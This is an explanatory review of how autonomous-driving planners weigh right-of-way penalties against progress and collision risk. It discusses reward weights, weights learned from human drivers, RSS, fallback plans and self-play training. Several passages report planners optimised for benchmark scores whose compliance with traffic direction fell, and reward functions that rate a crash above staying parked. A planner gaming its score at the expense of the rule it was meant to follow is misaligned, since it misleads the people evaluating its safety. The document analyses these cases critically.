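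Some designers consider both violations and overcaution when setting penalties. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a training reward that penalizes traffic violations heavily and gives a moderate reward for correct stops, such as at a red light. The penalty for an unnecessary stop equals the reward for a correct one, to discourage overcautious driving. Other designers set weights from a general priority. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) gives the safe-distance term two-thirds of the weight because the task is safety-critical, and splits the rest equally between progress and an auxiliary term. Prioritizing safety is reasonable, but it is no particular reason to choose two-thirds over nine-tenths.

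Converting weights into a common unit can reveal preferences that are hard to see in the numbers themselves. Sarkar (2022), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, modelled drivers at a busy intersection with a utility function of three terms:

- The gap to other vehicles scores between −1 and 1, with a weight of 0.25.
- Progress scores between 0 and 1, reaching 1 at 100 metres, with a weight of 0.25.
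- Failing to wait for a pedestrian who has the right of way scores −1, and anything else scores 1, with a weight of 0.5.

Failing to wait therefore loses a full point. Progress can add at most a quarter of a point, so the modelled driver never breaks this rule to save time. But hitting another vehicle instead of leaving a wide gap loses only half a point, so the same driver would hit a car rather than go ahead of the pedestrian. This ordering makes some sense because no other term covers hitting a pedestrian, so the penalty has to represent the possible injury as well as the broken rule. The drawback is that the penalty is the same whether the pedestrian is in front of the bumper or still near the kerb.

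*Driving is a Game* (2025) also gives evidence that exact weights matter little. For a planner that combines prediction with game theory, varying the reward weights had only a minor effect on performance in a set of difficult scenes. This fits the worked example, where A behaves identically for every k between 8 and 34. Removing a term altogether reduced performance more, especially when it was the progress term. But the planner's reward has no right-of-way term, and an average over many scenes can hide the few in which a weight crosses a limit like 8 or 34 in the example.

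### Auditing the preferences a weight implies

A designer can judge weights by working out which outcomes they favour, instead of by watching how the car drives. Knox and colleagues proposed eight such checks for reward functions, most of which also apply to a planner's cost function. One check compares a trip on which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one on which it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Nine of the ten reward functions they studied closely allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine scored the trip with the crash higher.

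Another check adds a successful trip and looks for the crash rate at which the function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If G is the total reward for a trip and p the probability of success, this happens when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per crash and compared the results with US accident figures. None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose crash risk they estimated at 37 times that of a sober driver of the same age. The strictest would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the nine came from a racing game, where such standards don't apply, and the others were research projects rather than products. They were still attempts to specify good driving, and most failed a check that takes a few minutes.

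Some later reward functions are no better. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated vehicles receive 1 for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 for a collision, after which they can keep driving. A vehicle that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, while one that never moves scores 0. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) is 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Ignoring smaller rewards for speed and progress, a car that hit a pedestrian or cyclist on five trips out of eight and arrived on the other three would score the same as one that never set off. Safe reinforcement learning usually limits risk separately from the reward, so the car may drive much better than this calculation suggests.

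Knox and colleagues also check for missing terms. Leaving a term out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one such omission in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. The original scoring formula of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, gives no weight to driving in the right direction. The researchers constructed 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical in everything the formula scores. In each pair, one trajectory followed the route and the other went against the direction of traffic, by an average of 8.8 metres. The average scores differed by about 0.00002.

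Zhu and colleagues examined planners whose developers had optimised them for such scores. In two versions of one planner, the score rose by about 0.04 while compliance with the driving direction fell by about 0.01. Another planner improved on both, so compliance with a rule can fall when the formula has no term for it, but does not always do so. The formula also has no term for right of way, so a planner optimised for it scores higher by going out of turn whenever this brings more progress without a collision, a near miss or discomfort.

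Right-of-way penalties are also prone to the opposite fault, counting the same harm twice. Going ahead of B raises the predicted probability of a collision, so A's cost function already includes that danger. A designer who sets k to reflect the same danger counts it again and pushes k towards the upper limit. The penalty should cover only the remaining harm, which is B's braking and delay and the damage to other drivers' confidence that such cars will wait. B's delay may be only 4 seconds, less than the 8 that A saves by forcing its way in, so a planner that minimised everyone's total delay would let A go. The law requires A to wait, so a penalty based on B's delay alone would be too small.

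### Learning weights from drivers

Engineers can also learn the weights from people's driving, as Aurora does for its scoring function. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses a common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The planner generates a set of candidate motions, and the researchers treat the one closest to the driver's actual motion as the driver's choice. They assume that the driver picks candidate i with a probability proportional to exp(−w·fᵢ), where fᵢ lists the candidate's features, such as delay, and w lists the weights. A computer then searches for the non-negative weights that make the observed choices most probable.

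For a driver at a junction who can either wait t seconds or go out of turn at once, the model gives

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(k − t))),

where β measures how consistently drivers choose the cheaper option. Suppose that 5% of drivers go out of turn when the wait is 8 seconds and 20% do so when it is 20 seconds. The two equations give a β of 0.13 and a k of about 31. In a town where people break the rule twice as often, 10% and 40% of the time, k comes out at about 23.

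A planner that always picks the best-scoring manoeuvre would never force its way in after 8 or 20 seconds with either value, although many of the drivers it learned from did. If 60% of drivers went out of turn when the wait was 8 seconds, the fitted k would be below 8 and the planner would go out of turn every time. A planner with weights learned this way therefore always does what most drivers did in the same situation, even if most of them broke the rule.

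The method's main problem, according to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), is that different sets of weights can explain the same behaviour. For example, someone who watched a perfectly consistent driver in the two situations that gave the limits on k could conclude only that k lay between 8 and 34. The maximum-entropy method reduces this ambiguity by using how often people choose each option, but it needs enough data on the rare, difficult situations. Knox and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to check learned weights without already knowing the right ones, and suggest auditing them in the same way as hand-set weights.

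Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, tried to infer how drivers trade safety against progress from 4,396 real encounters, which involved turns at a signalised intersection, entries to roundabouts and pedestrian crosswalks. In one example, a driver wants to turn while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If the two weights add up to 1, waiting is better whenever the weight on safety is at least 0.39. Seeing one driver wait therefore shows only that the weight is between 0.39 and 1.

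Some weighted sum of safety and progress could explain each choice in the data, and the estimated weights clustered near the extremes, as if drivers cared almost entirely about one or the other. The method probably produces part of this pattern, because of all the weights that fit a choice, it selects those that give the chosen action the highest score. In the turning example, that is a safety weight of 1. Where the weights differed significantly with speed, faster drivers put less weight on safety.

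Sarkar and colleagues also tested a threshold model, in which a driver considers a manoeuvre's progress only if its safety exceeds a minimum. The minimum varied less with speed than the weights did, differing significantly in 42% of comparisons, against 72% for the weights. With these estimates, both models predicted drivers' choices better than a fixed half-and-half weighting. The weighted sum predicted better at the intersection and roundabouts, and the threshold model did better at crosswalks, where drivers are more cautious. A single k fitted to all these places would describe none of them well.

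A model of pure rule-following made worse predictions than the others. This is weaker evidence against right of way than it may seem, because the model's rule was to always wait for other vehicles and pedestrians, even where the law would let a yielding driver go first.

### Whether learned weights import rule-breaking

Learning from people makes sense if they mostly drive as the designer wants. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) recommends inverse reinforcement learning for driving because examples of expert behaviour "already reflect the rules and preferences we wish to encode". It also treats imperfect experts as a central concern, and traffic data justify that concern.

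In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) measured how closely drivers in Waymo's recordings from six US cities followed two rules. Just over half always stayed three seconds behind the vehicle in front, and most of the rest came fairly close. The three-second gap is a recommendation, so a shorter one may be legal. Drivers strictly obeyed speed limits more than 60% of the time, and few exceeded the limit by more than a quarter. Neither rule concerns priority, but the Swedish observations of drivers failing to yield to cyclists suggest that they follow priority rules no more closely.

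These habits also vary by place. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a set of drone recordings of signalised intersections in several Chinese cities, shows that rates of rule-breaking vary widely between intersections. A k learned in one city may therefore be wrong for another, even if the law is the same.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives direct evidence that violations in demonstrations carry over to the trained model. The study trained a driving model to imitate expert demonstrations and tested it against UK Highway Code rules. The model followed a safe-speed rule in 100% of cases in clear weather and on wet roads, but in only 43.6% on icy roads, where the demonstrations often broke the rule. Further training with a reward for following the rules raised compliance on ice to 100%. The model copied actions instead of learning penalty weights, but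 demonstrations that break a rule would affect learned weights too.

A scoring rule meant to be fair to human drivers can also introduce rule-breaking into training. The newer version of NAVSIM's score does not penalize a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too, so that manoeuvres justified by the circumstances are not punished. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used set of training labels that applies this rule to 16,384 candidate trajectories in each scene. When the human failed a test, the software marked every candidate as passing it. This happened in 12.2% of 103,288 scenes, mostly because the human drifted out of the lane. In 2,156 scenes, it happened because the human failed the traffic-light test.

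The traffic-light cases may be less alarming than they sound. In about half of them, every candidate had failed, which suggests that the car was already past the line or that the test was wrong. In the rest, the labels erased the difference between candidates that obeyed the light and those that didn't. When Guo and colleagues briefly continued training a planner on the original labels, without forgiveness, its lane-keeping score rose by 2.5 to 3.5 points in the test scenes where forgiveness applied, but its successive plans became less consistent and its overall score didn't clearly change.

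Forgiveness can also hide failure. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) describes a numerical fault that made the simulated human driver fail basic tests. Forgiveness then removed the penalty for these failures, for the human and the planners alike. A planner that ignored its surroundings scored 79.6, ahead of the human's 74.0. With forgiveness switched off, both scored about zero, which exposed the fault.

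However, some human deviations are good driving, and a designer who filters out all deviations loses the good ones too. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DriveCritic* that trained human drivers scored only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1 on the newer NAVSIM formula, mainly because they sometimes left the centre of their lane or made less progress than a full score requires. One of the researchers compared 663 pairs of trajectories in which one kept to its lane better and the other made more progress, and preferred the human's in 92% of them. Often the driver had moved over slightly to pass a stopped vehicle. In 503 pairs that differed only in progress, the researcher preferred the human's trajectory 60% of the time. These are one expert's judgements, on scenes picked because the formula was likely to be wrong.

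Leaving the lane to pass a stopped vehicle and pushing in ahead of B both depart from the usual rule, but pushing in makes someone else brake, so a designer has grounds to learn some weights and fix others. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) presents a related method that learns weights on formal rules from people's preferences or demonstrations while guaranteeing safety. The paper tests it on robot navigation and Formula 1 data, so the method's value for right of way is unproven. For car A, a designer could learn the weights on comfort and following distance from good drivers, and set k by hand between the two limits, regardless of how many local drivers push in.

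## Planning for road users who do not yield

If A instead comes from the right in the example and B has to yield, the penalty for going out of turn no longer affects A, whose choice then depends on the collision term K(m). This term depends on the probability that A's planner assigns to B failing to wait.

### How far to rely on priority

Suppose that 1% of drivers in B's position fail to yield. If A drives through regardless, its expected crash cost is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 seconds, against 4 seconds for slowing down and letting B pass. On those numbers nobody should ever use their priority. But A can still brake when it sees that B is not stopping. If late braking avoids 95% of the resulting crashes, going costs

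0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5 seconds,

which is slightly worse than waiting. If late braking avoids 98% of them, going costs 2 seconds and A should go. It is reasonable to use priority because A can abort.

| Drivers who fail to yield | Cost of going, no late braking | Late braking avoids 95% | Late braking avoids 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 10 |
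| 30% | 3,000 | 150 | 60 |

The bottom row uses the rate at which Swedish drivers failed to yield to cyclists at signed crossings. A road user who met drivers like that could not rely on priority. The 4-second delay for waiting assumes that B goes immediately. But B was probably going to yield, so it may hesitate too, and in the crossing game a standoff delayed each driver by 8 seconds. If waiting delays A by 8 seconds, A should go even when late braking avoids only 95% of crashes.

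A can also delay its decision. At 10 metres a second, with half a second to react and braking at 5 m/s², it needs 15 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed until it is 15 metres from the conflict zone and still stop in time. A driver in B who plans to brake gently, at 2 m/s², has to start 25 metres out. By the time A has to choose, most drivers who are going to yield have visibly slowed.

Suppose that 90% of them have, and that nobody who is going to fail to yield has. If B is slowing, A can go. If B is not, the chance that it will fail to yield has risen from 1% to

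0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 9%,

and A should brake. A then brakes in about 11% of encounters and loses 0.4 seconds on average, a tenth of what it would lose by always waiting. It can improve on this by easing off a little as it approaches. At 8 metres a second it needs only 10.4 metres to stop, so it can watch B for almost 5 metres longer.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) includes a simulation of such an abort. An autonomous car turning left at a busy intersection plans to cross because no vehicle with priority is near and an impatient driver shows no sign of moving. That driver then cuts in front, so the car brakes hard and follows.

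### Right of way is given, not taken

A car cannot be ready for every failure by other road users, so the designer still has to decide which ones it should be ready for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with others on every side. No action it takes can guarantee that the others won't hit it, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep it off the road.

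Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS formalises the legal duty of care by specifying what a driver may reasonably assume about others. One rule is "Right-of-way is given, not taken", and another requires a driver to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing a different one.

For two crossing routes, RSS turns priority into a condition on distance. The situation is safe as long as the car without priority could still stop short of the other route, even if it first accelerated for the whole of its response time. Let v be its speed, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration the rules allow and b the braking they require. The distance it needs is

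vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b).

With illustrative values of 1 second for ρ, 2 m/s² for a and 4 m/s² for b, B needs 29 metres at 10 m/s. The situation is also safe if one car is far enough ahead for the other to stop behind it, or if the two cannot reach the crossing point at the same time.

Once B is closer than 29 metres and neither of the other conditions holds, B has one second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more. During that second A may drive normally. If B fails to brake, A must take evasive action if a manoeuvre exists that would avoid the collision, assuming B carries on as it is, without breaking A's duties to other road users. In the example both cars are then 19 metres from the conflict zone, and A can stop by braking at 2.6 m/s². A therefore gives up its priority only once B has clearly broken the rule, when A can still stop easily.

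The same reasoning applies to traffic lights. A driver with a green light who sees a car stuck in the junction must brake for it if there is room to stop, even though that car's route has a red light. A driver with a green light may also drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, the driver must stop. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is hit, RSS does not hold the driver responsible.

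RSS cannot prevent every crash when other drivers break the rules. Suppose B stops at the line, then pulls out when A is 8 metres away and cannot stop in time. Under RSS, B is to blame, but the cars still crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, notes that the safety proof assumes that other vehicles act responsibly. If they don't, A can show that it was not at fault, but its passengers may still be hurt.

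The parameters determine how much an autonomous vehicle relies on other drivers to behave reasonably. For example, the formula for following another car requires the designer to choose the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. If that value is infinite, the vehicle must treat every car ahead as a stationary object, which makes normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values because each one determines what one road user may assume about another.

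Zhao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, object that RSS makes lane changes too rare. They say it lets a car change lanes only when this affects nobody, and then relies on others to yield without having asked them. This is a harsh reading, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves reject as over-cautious any rule that lane changes must not disturb other drivers. Zhao and colleagues' alternative still has some appeal. It divides the space in front of a car into a forbidden area, which nobody may enter, and a negotiable area, which the car's driver may give up when another driver signals. In simulations, cars using this method changed lanes successfully more often than cars following RSS. The basic method assumes that every driver knows the same principles and will negotiate, though Zhao and colleagues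 also simulate failed negotiations.

### What counts as foreseeable

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard written by a working group at the engineering association IEEE, sets out such assumptions. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that a safety model must take into account at a minimum. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, explains how to pick the scenarios that apply and find suitable values. The standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee a safe vehicle. *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), a review that accompanies the standard, states that relying on traffic rules alone is not enough.

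The standard is of limited help with priority. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), it covers only a minimum set of assumptions about motion and leaves regulators and manufacturers to refine them. A's designer can use motion limits to estimate how quickly B could pull out, but not how often drivers ignore the sign. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived numerical limits from recorded traffic for four scenarios, but left intersections and roundabouts for later work. The designer therefore needs another source for figures like the 1% in the worked example, for each kind of junction.

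The figure may also depend on who made B. If B were one of the research vehicles that Jian and colleagues monitored, most of which failed to yield properly, an estimate based on human drivers would be far too low. Human habits such as braking early would also be weaker evidence of what B was about to do.

### Fallback manoeuvres

Another approach is to let A act on an optimistic plan only while it can still avoid a collision. Naumann and Stiller add this as a separate check to a planner that minimises the summed costs of all the vehicles. If A has to give way, its plan must rule out a collision whatever the others do. If A has priority, or no rule decides who has it, the plan must rule out a collision provided that the others obey the rules.

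The check is simple because the paths are fixed and a collision is possible only where they overlap. At each time step, the software checks whether A could respond to anything B might do to cause a collision. If B is due to go first, it can cause a collision only by slowing down, so A must be able to stop before the zone. If A is due to go first, B can cause one only by speeding up, so A must be able to clear the zone sooner or stop. These emergency responses can go up to the car's physical limits, however uncomfortable, because A will rarely carry them out. The software tries the plans it ranks best first and stops at one with a valid fallback. If no plan has a valid fallback, the car makes an emergency stop.

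The more lenient standard for a car with priority lets it keep moving. Suppose car A approaches with priority while car B waits at the line of a side road. B could pull out at any moment, so a planner that had to be safe against every physically possible move would slow A almost to a standstill at every side road with a car waiting in it. But the same standard is doubtful where no right-of-way rule applies, because the other driver then has no rule to follow. Two cars meeting at an unsigned bottleneck could each assume that the other would give way.

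*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner that repeats a check of this sort at every step. The car follows a hopeful plan only if a safe fallback will exist at the next step for every position the others could reach by then. Otherwise it carries out the fallback from the previous step. If the car starts safe and the set of reachable positions is large enough, it always has a safe trajectory. In practice, the planner uses traffic rules to limit the set, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who breaks the rules in a way the designer left out. The designer again has to choose how much to trust B.

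A fallback is more useful if A's ordinary plan already accounts for it. In contingency planning, as *CoPlanner* (2025) defines it, the car follows the same short first segment in every plausible future and has a different continuation for each. A's first segment would run from 30 to 15 metres, after which A would drive on if B brakes and stop if B doesn't. A planner with one forecast has to commit to a single continuation from the start.

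How well a contingency plan works depends partly on when it branches. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) compared plans with one branching point and plans with several, in situations where the car meets drivers with uncertain intentions one after another. With one branching point, the car either committed itself before it knew enough about the later encounter or drove too cautiously. With several, it overtook slower traffic among four vehicles that each had two possible intentions, sixteen combinations in all. Plans with several branching points were not better in every simulation, however, and the planner took a median of 2.14 seconds per problem, which is too long for a car that has to replan several times a second.

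*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, distinguishes passive planners, which take forecasts of other road users as given, from active planners, whose forecasts depend on what the car does. The difference matters when car A has priority over car B. B may wait only because A is plainly not slowing down, and a passive planner in A would not account for the effect of A's speed on B.

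### Priority inside the predictions

With PDM-Closed's constant-speed forecast, A would brake for cars that were about to yield to it. A designer can correct this by putting the rule into the forecast instead of into A's cost function.

*Comfortable Priority Handling with Predictive Velocity Optimization for Intersection Crossings* (Puphal, Probst and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner developed at Honda that chooses a speed profile by weighing collision risk against travel time and comfort. The planner does not penalize breaking priority rules, but uses them to predict what the other car will do. It predicts that the other car will hold its speed briefly, then accelerate if it has priority or slow down if it must yield. If the other car must yield, the planner also gives less weight to collision risks further in the future, while close dangers keep their full weight.

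In one set of simulations, the Honda planner's car started 40 metres from the junction at 10 metres a second, while the other car approached at different speeds and accelerations. When the other car came from the right, and so had priority, the planner's car tended to go first if the other car was travelling at less than about 7 metres a second. When the other car came from the left, the limit was about 10. The changed forecast was enough to make the planner's car yield or go first in roughly the right situations without any penalty.

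The planner's car also sometimes sped up to as much as 17.5 metres a second (63 km/h) while using its priority, because the planner predicted that the car from the left would stop. The higher speed makes it harder to abort. When the prediction was wrong, the planner's car eventually stopped and gave way, with the roughest braking of the test.

The researchers then ran more than 2,000 simulations with random junction shapes and a lower speed limit. In half of them, the other driver ignored the planner's car until the two were 10 metres apart. There were no collisions, and the measured time gap between the cars stayed above half a second in every run. When the other driver obeyed the rule, the ride was comfortable about 99% of the time. When the driver didn't, the ride was fairly smooth in about 90% of runs, but in under 1% the jerk reached 13 m/s³, about twice the level common in emergency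 manoeuvres. The result is encouraging for drivers who notice the car late, but it doesn't cover those who never notice it, since every simulated driver who ignored the car began to react at 10 metres.

The forecast can also be a probability instead of a firm expectation. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) reports that, in early simulations, planners that kept probabilities for other drivers' intentions predicted those intentions better and chose safer actions than planners that did not. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, explains that violations such as running a red light are so rare in recorded driving that a model trained on it may in effect assume that everybody complies. One remedy it describes is a neural network trained to detect when a driver is about to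 break a rule. The network's inputs measure how close the driver is to a violation, for example whether the driver is approaching a stop sign too fast. Such a warning serves the same purpose as the Bayesian step in the worked example, where seeing B fail to slow raised the risk from 1% to 9%.

### Estimating what kind of driver it is

Some game-theoretic planners go further and estimate the other driver's character. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure of selfishness from psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle φ that sets how a driver weighs their own reward against another's:

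utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

A driver with φ = 0 cares only about their own interests, and one with φ = 45° weighs their own and the other driver's equally. In the crossing game, B's utility is −4 sin φ if B goes and A waits, and −4 cos φ if B waits and A goes. B therefore prefers to wait when φ is above 45° and to go when it is below, as long as A adapts.

The planner estimates φ while driving. It predicts how B would move for each of several angles and keeps the angle whose prediction is closest to B's actual motion. On 92 recorded merges on a US highway, this method reduced the error in predicted positions by 25% compared with predicting each driver alone. A game in which everyone was purely selfish reduced it by about 5%.

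However, a selfish driver may still stop at every yield sign for fear of a crash or a fine, and a generous driver may miss the sign. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) notes that most research on social compliance in traffic still rates drivers on a scale from altruism to egoism, although people judge drivers partly by whether they respect right of way. A planner that infers character from motion alone can also misjudge a driver as timid when they are waiting for someone else, as happened in the three-car simulation described earlier.

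In 2018, Jaime Fisac and colleagues addressed the computing time that such games need. Their planner solved a simplified game over a long horizon and used the result to guide a detailed plan over a short one, so the car could account for its influence on other drivers in real time.

Recent studies compare such games with recorded traffic on a larger scale. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a game without priority rules to 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Each driver had ten individual parameters, including a delay in noticing others. Given only each vehicle's route, the model predicted the vehicles' positions better than a version in which drivers did not respond to one another. It was more accurate by 0.47 metres for vehicles that had others to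 interact with and by 0.07 metres for the rest, which is good evidence that the drivers anticipated each other.

The recordings contained almost no information about how drivers avoid imminent collisions. Cars kept so far apart that the conflict term in the model was rarely active, so very different weights on it fitted equally well. Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 conflicts in which two cars were due at the same point within two seconds of each other, closer than in any recording. With an ordinary weight, 43% ended in a collision. A weight ten times larger reduced this to 12%, and adding a much stiffer penalty for near-contact eliminated the remaining collisions without causing any deadlocks. A designer who fits a model to ordinary traffic therefore still has to decide separately how the car should treat a driver who doesn't yield.

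*Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) examined which driver reacts to which in six sets of recordings. Depending on the data and the type of encounter, the two drivers changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 34% to 59% of cases, too close together for the researchers to identify a leader. In 34% to 55%, one driver clearly changed speed first, and the order usually stayed the same for the rest of the encounter. But a clear order does not prove that the second driver was responding to the first. Among the pairs that the researchers could assess, only 41% showed a new change by one driver after the other's, and in the rest the other driver had already begun to adjust. A planner that always assumes one driver will react to the other's move, as many leader-and-follower games do, will often be wrong about why that driver is moving as they are.

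### When both cars wait

Caution can confuse other drivers. Suppose that autonomous vehicle A has priority but slows down because it is unsure whether B will yield. B's driver, who was about to stop, takes this as an offer to go first and starts to move. A's planner then detects that B is failing to yield and brakes harder, which confirms the driver's impression. If B's driver has second thoughts and stops too, both cars are at a standstill, and A's own braking was part of the reason its planner predicted that B might go.

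Pedestrians can misread a car in the same way. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a car travelling at 15 metres a second that approaches a group of people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might stumble or step out. Slowing down would help if that happened, but it also makes it more likely that somebody will think the car is yielding and cross on purpose. If slowing made stepping out ten times as likely and a crash after stepping out a tenth as likely, the number of crashes would be unchanged, though they would happen at lower speed.

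A can still slow down, but its planner should account for how its speed affects B, and half-measures can be worse than a clear choice. If A stops well short of the line and stays there, B's driver can tell that they may go, and if A holds a steady speed until the last point where it can safely stop, they can tell that it is using its priority. If both cars stop, A has the right to go and can move off slowly while watching B. It doesn't need the random creeping that breaks a four-car deadlock, which is necessary only when no one has priority.

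Drivers only occasionally give up priority for each other. Naumann and Stiller cite a study of German traffic that found about one cooperative act per road user per hour. A car that gives up its priority at every second junction would therefore behave very differently from what people expect.

### Taking advantage of a cautious car

Schwarting and colleagues warn that conservative driving leaves autonomous vehicles vulnerable to aggressive drivers. In 2018, the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball made a more general argument by modelling a crossing as a game between pedestrians and cars. He argued that because autonomous vehicles avoid risk, pedestrians can step out in front of them with impunity. He expected this to favour neighbourhoods built around walking, and to make the vehicles less attractive to buyers because they would be slow in town.

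In the crossing game, if B knows for certain that A will brake, B loses nothing by going and 4 seconds by waiting, so B goes every time, regardless of the sign. The rule no longer determines who goes first, because it worked only as long as B expected A to use its priority.

The delay can grow quickly. Suppose that pedestrians arrive at random at a place where cars have priority, that all of them step out at once, and that A needs a gap of T seconds to get through. If λ pedestrians arrive per second, the average wait is

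(e^(λT) − λT − 1) / λ.

When T is 6 seconds, A waits about 6 seconds if one pedestrian arrives every five seconds, 32 seconds if one arrives every two seconds, and more than six minutes if one arrives every second. A human driver gets through the same crowd by edging forward until somebody stops.

But exploitation requires B's driver to be very sure that A will brake. If A's late braking avoids 98% of crashes, a driver who pulls out on purpose accepts an expected loss of 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 seconds to save 4. With these numbers, pulling out is worthwhile only if A's braking succeeds more than 99.96% of the time. It is much safer if A slows early at every junction, because B's driver can see A giving way before pulling out. Cars that slow down just in case are therefore the easiest to exploit. Pedestrians can exploit A more easily than drivers can, because they can step out while the car still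 has plenty of room to stop. With human drivers, pedestrians hold back partly because they fear the driver hasn't noticed them.

This reasoning assumes that people weigh the consequences, but most also follow priority rules out of habit. It therefore indicates how strong the incentive to exploit a car is, but not how many people will act on it. That number could also change as people gain experience with the vehicles.

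A planner could remove the incentive to take A's turn only by sometimes not stopping, even if that meant hitting someone. RSS forbids this because it requires a car to avoid any collision it can, and no regulator is likely to allow it. The planner can still be firm earlier on. It can hold its speed while B still has time to stop, move off promptly when its turn comes, and brake for anyone who has entered the road. Anyone who wants to take A's turn then has to step or drive out in front of a car that has not yet slowed down. Some people will still do this, and each time A will be delayed by a few seconds and its passengers will have an uncomfortable stop.

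## Right-of-way penalties in learned planners

A learned planner uses a policy, a neural network that maps the car's observations to steering and acceleration, and this policy yields only if it learned to in training. It can learn this through reinforcement learning only if yielding earns more reward than pushing in, and through imitation learning only if the recorded drivers yielded in similar situations. Penalties can be part of the training reward, and they also appear in the benchmark scores developers use to judge the finished planner.

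### Yielding without a rule

In self-play, every car in the simulation runs the same policy, and the learning algorithm improves that policy using every car's experience. At first the cars steer almost at random and crash. Braking for a car that is about to cross prevents some of the crashes, so the algorithm makes the cars brake this way more often. Once cars brake for each other fairly predictably, a car also does better if it keeps going when the other slows down.

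In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly without colliding, but gave them no road rules. Seven social driving behaviours emerged, ranging from obeying traffic signals to following lanes. Noisy perception and the density of cars were crucial. Both fit the crossing game, because a car that sees others only roughly can't count on getting through a small gap, so it gains more from a signal that every car can see, and a car on an empty road has nobody to coordinate with.

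In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users in each world. It randomizes most of the coefficients in the nine-term reward for each road user, so that some drive cautiously and others aggressively.

| Term | What the car gains or loses |
|---|---|
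| Goal | gains 1 at each waypoint and at the destination |
| Collision | loses 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | loses 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | loses up to 0.1 per step for each limit on acceleration or jerk that it exceeds |
| Lane | loses a little for driving against the lane's direction or away from its centre |
| Speed | gains 0.0025 a second when moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s |
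| Reversing | loses up to 0.0075 a second |
| Stop line | loses 0 to 1 for crossing the line at a red light |
| Time | loses 0.000025 a second, except when stationary |

None of these terms depends on who should go first at a junction without lights. Even so, the trained cars took turns where lanes merged, got through roundabouts and uncontrolled junctions, and turned left across oncoming traffic. In one test, closed roads forced three streams of traffic to merge into one. Early in training, only the cars turning right succeeded. The cars learned left turns and U-turns later, and after a trillion simulated steps every car got through reliably. When all the cars used cautious settings, they covered an average of 3 million km between incidents.

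Running a red light, by contrast, had its own penalty. The paper's main text also lists a penalty for running stop signs, but its appendix defines one only for red lights. The main text is probably right. Gigaflow's policy almost never ran a stop sign in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that requires a full stop even at an empty junction. Without a penalty, the policy would have had little reason to stop there.

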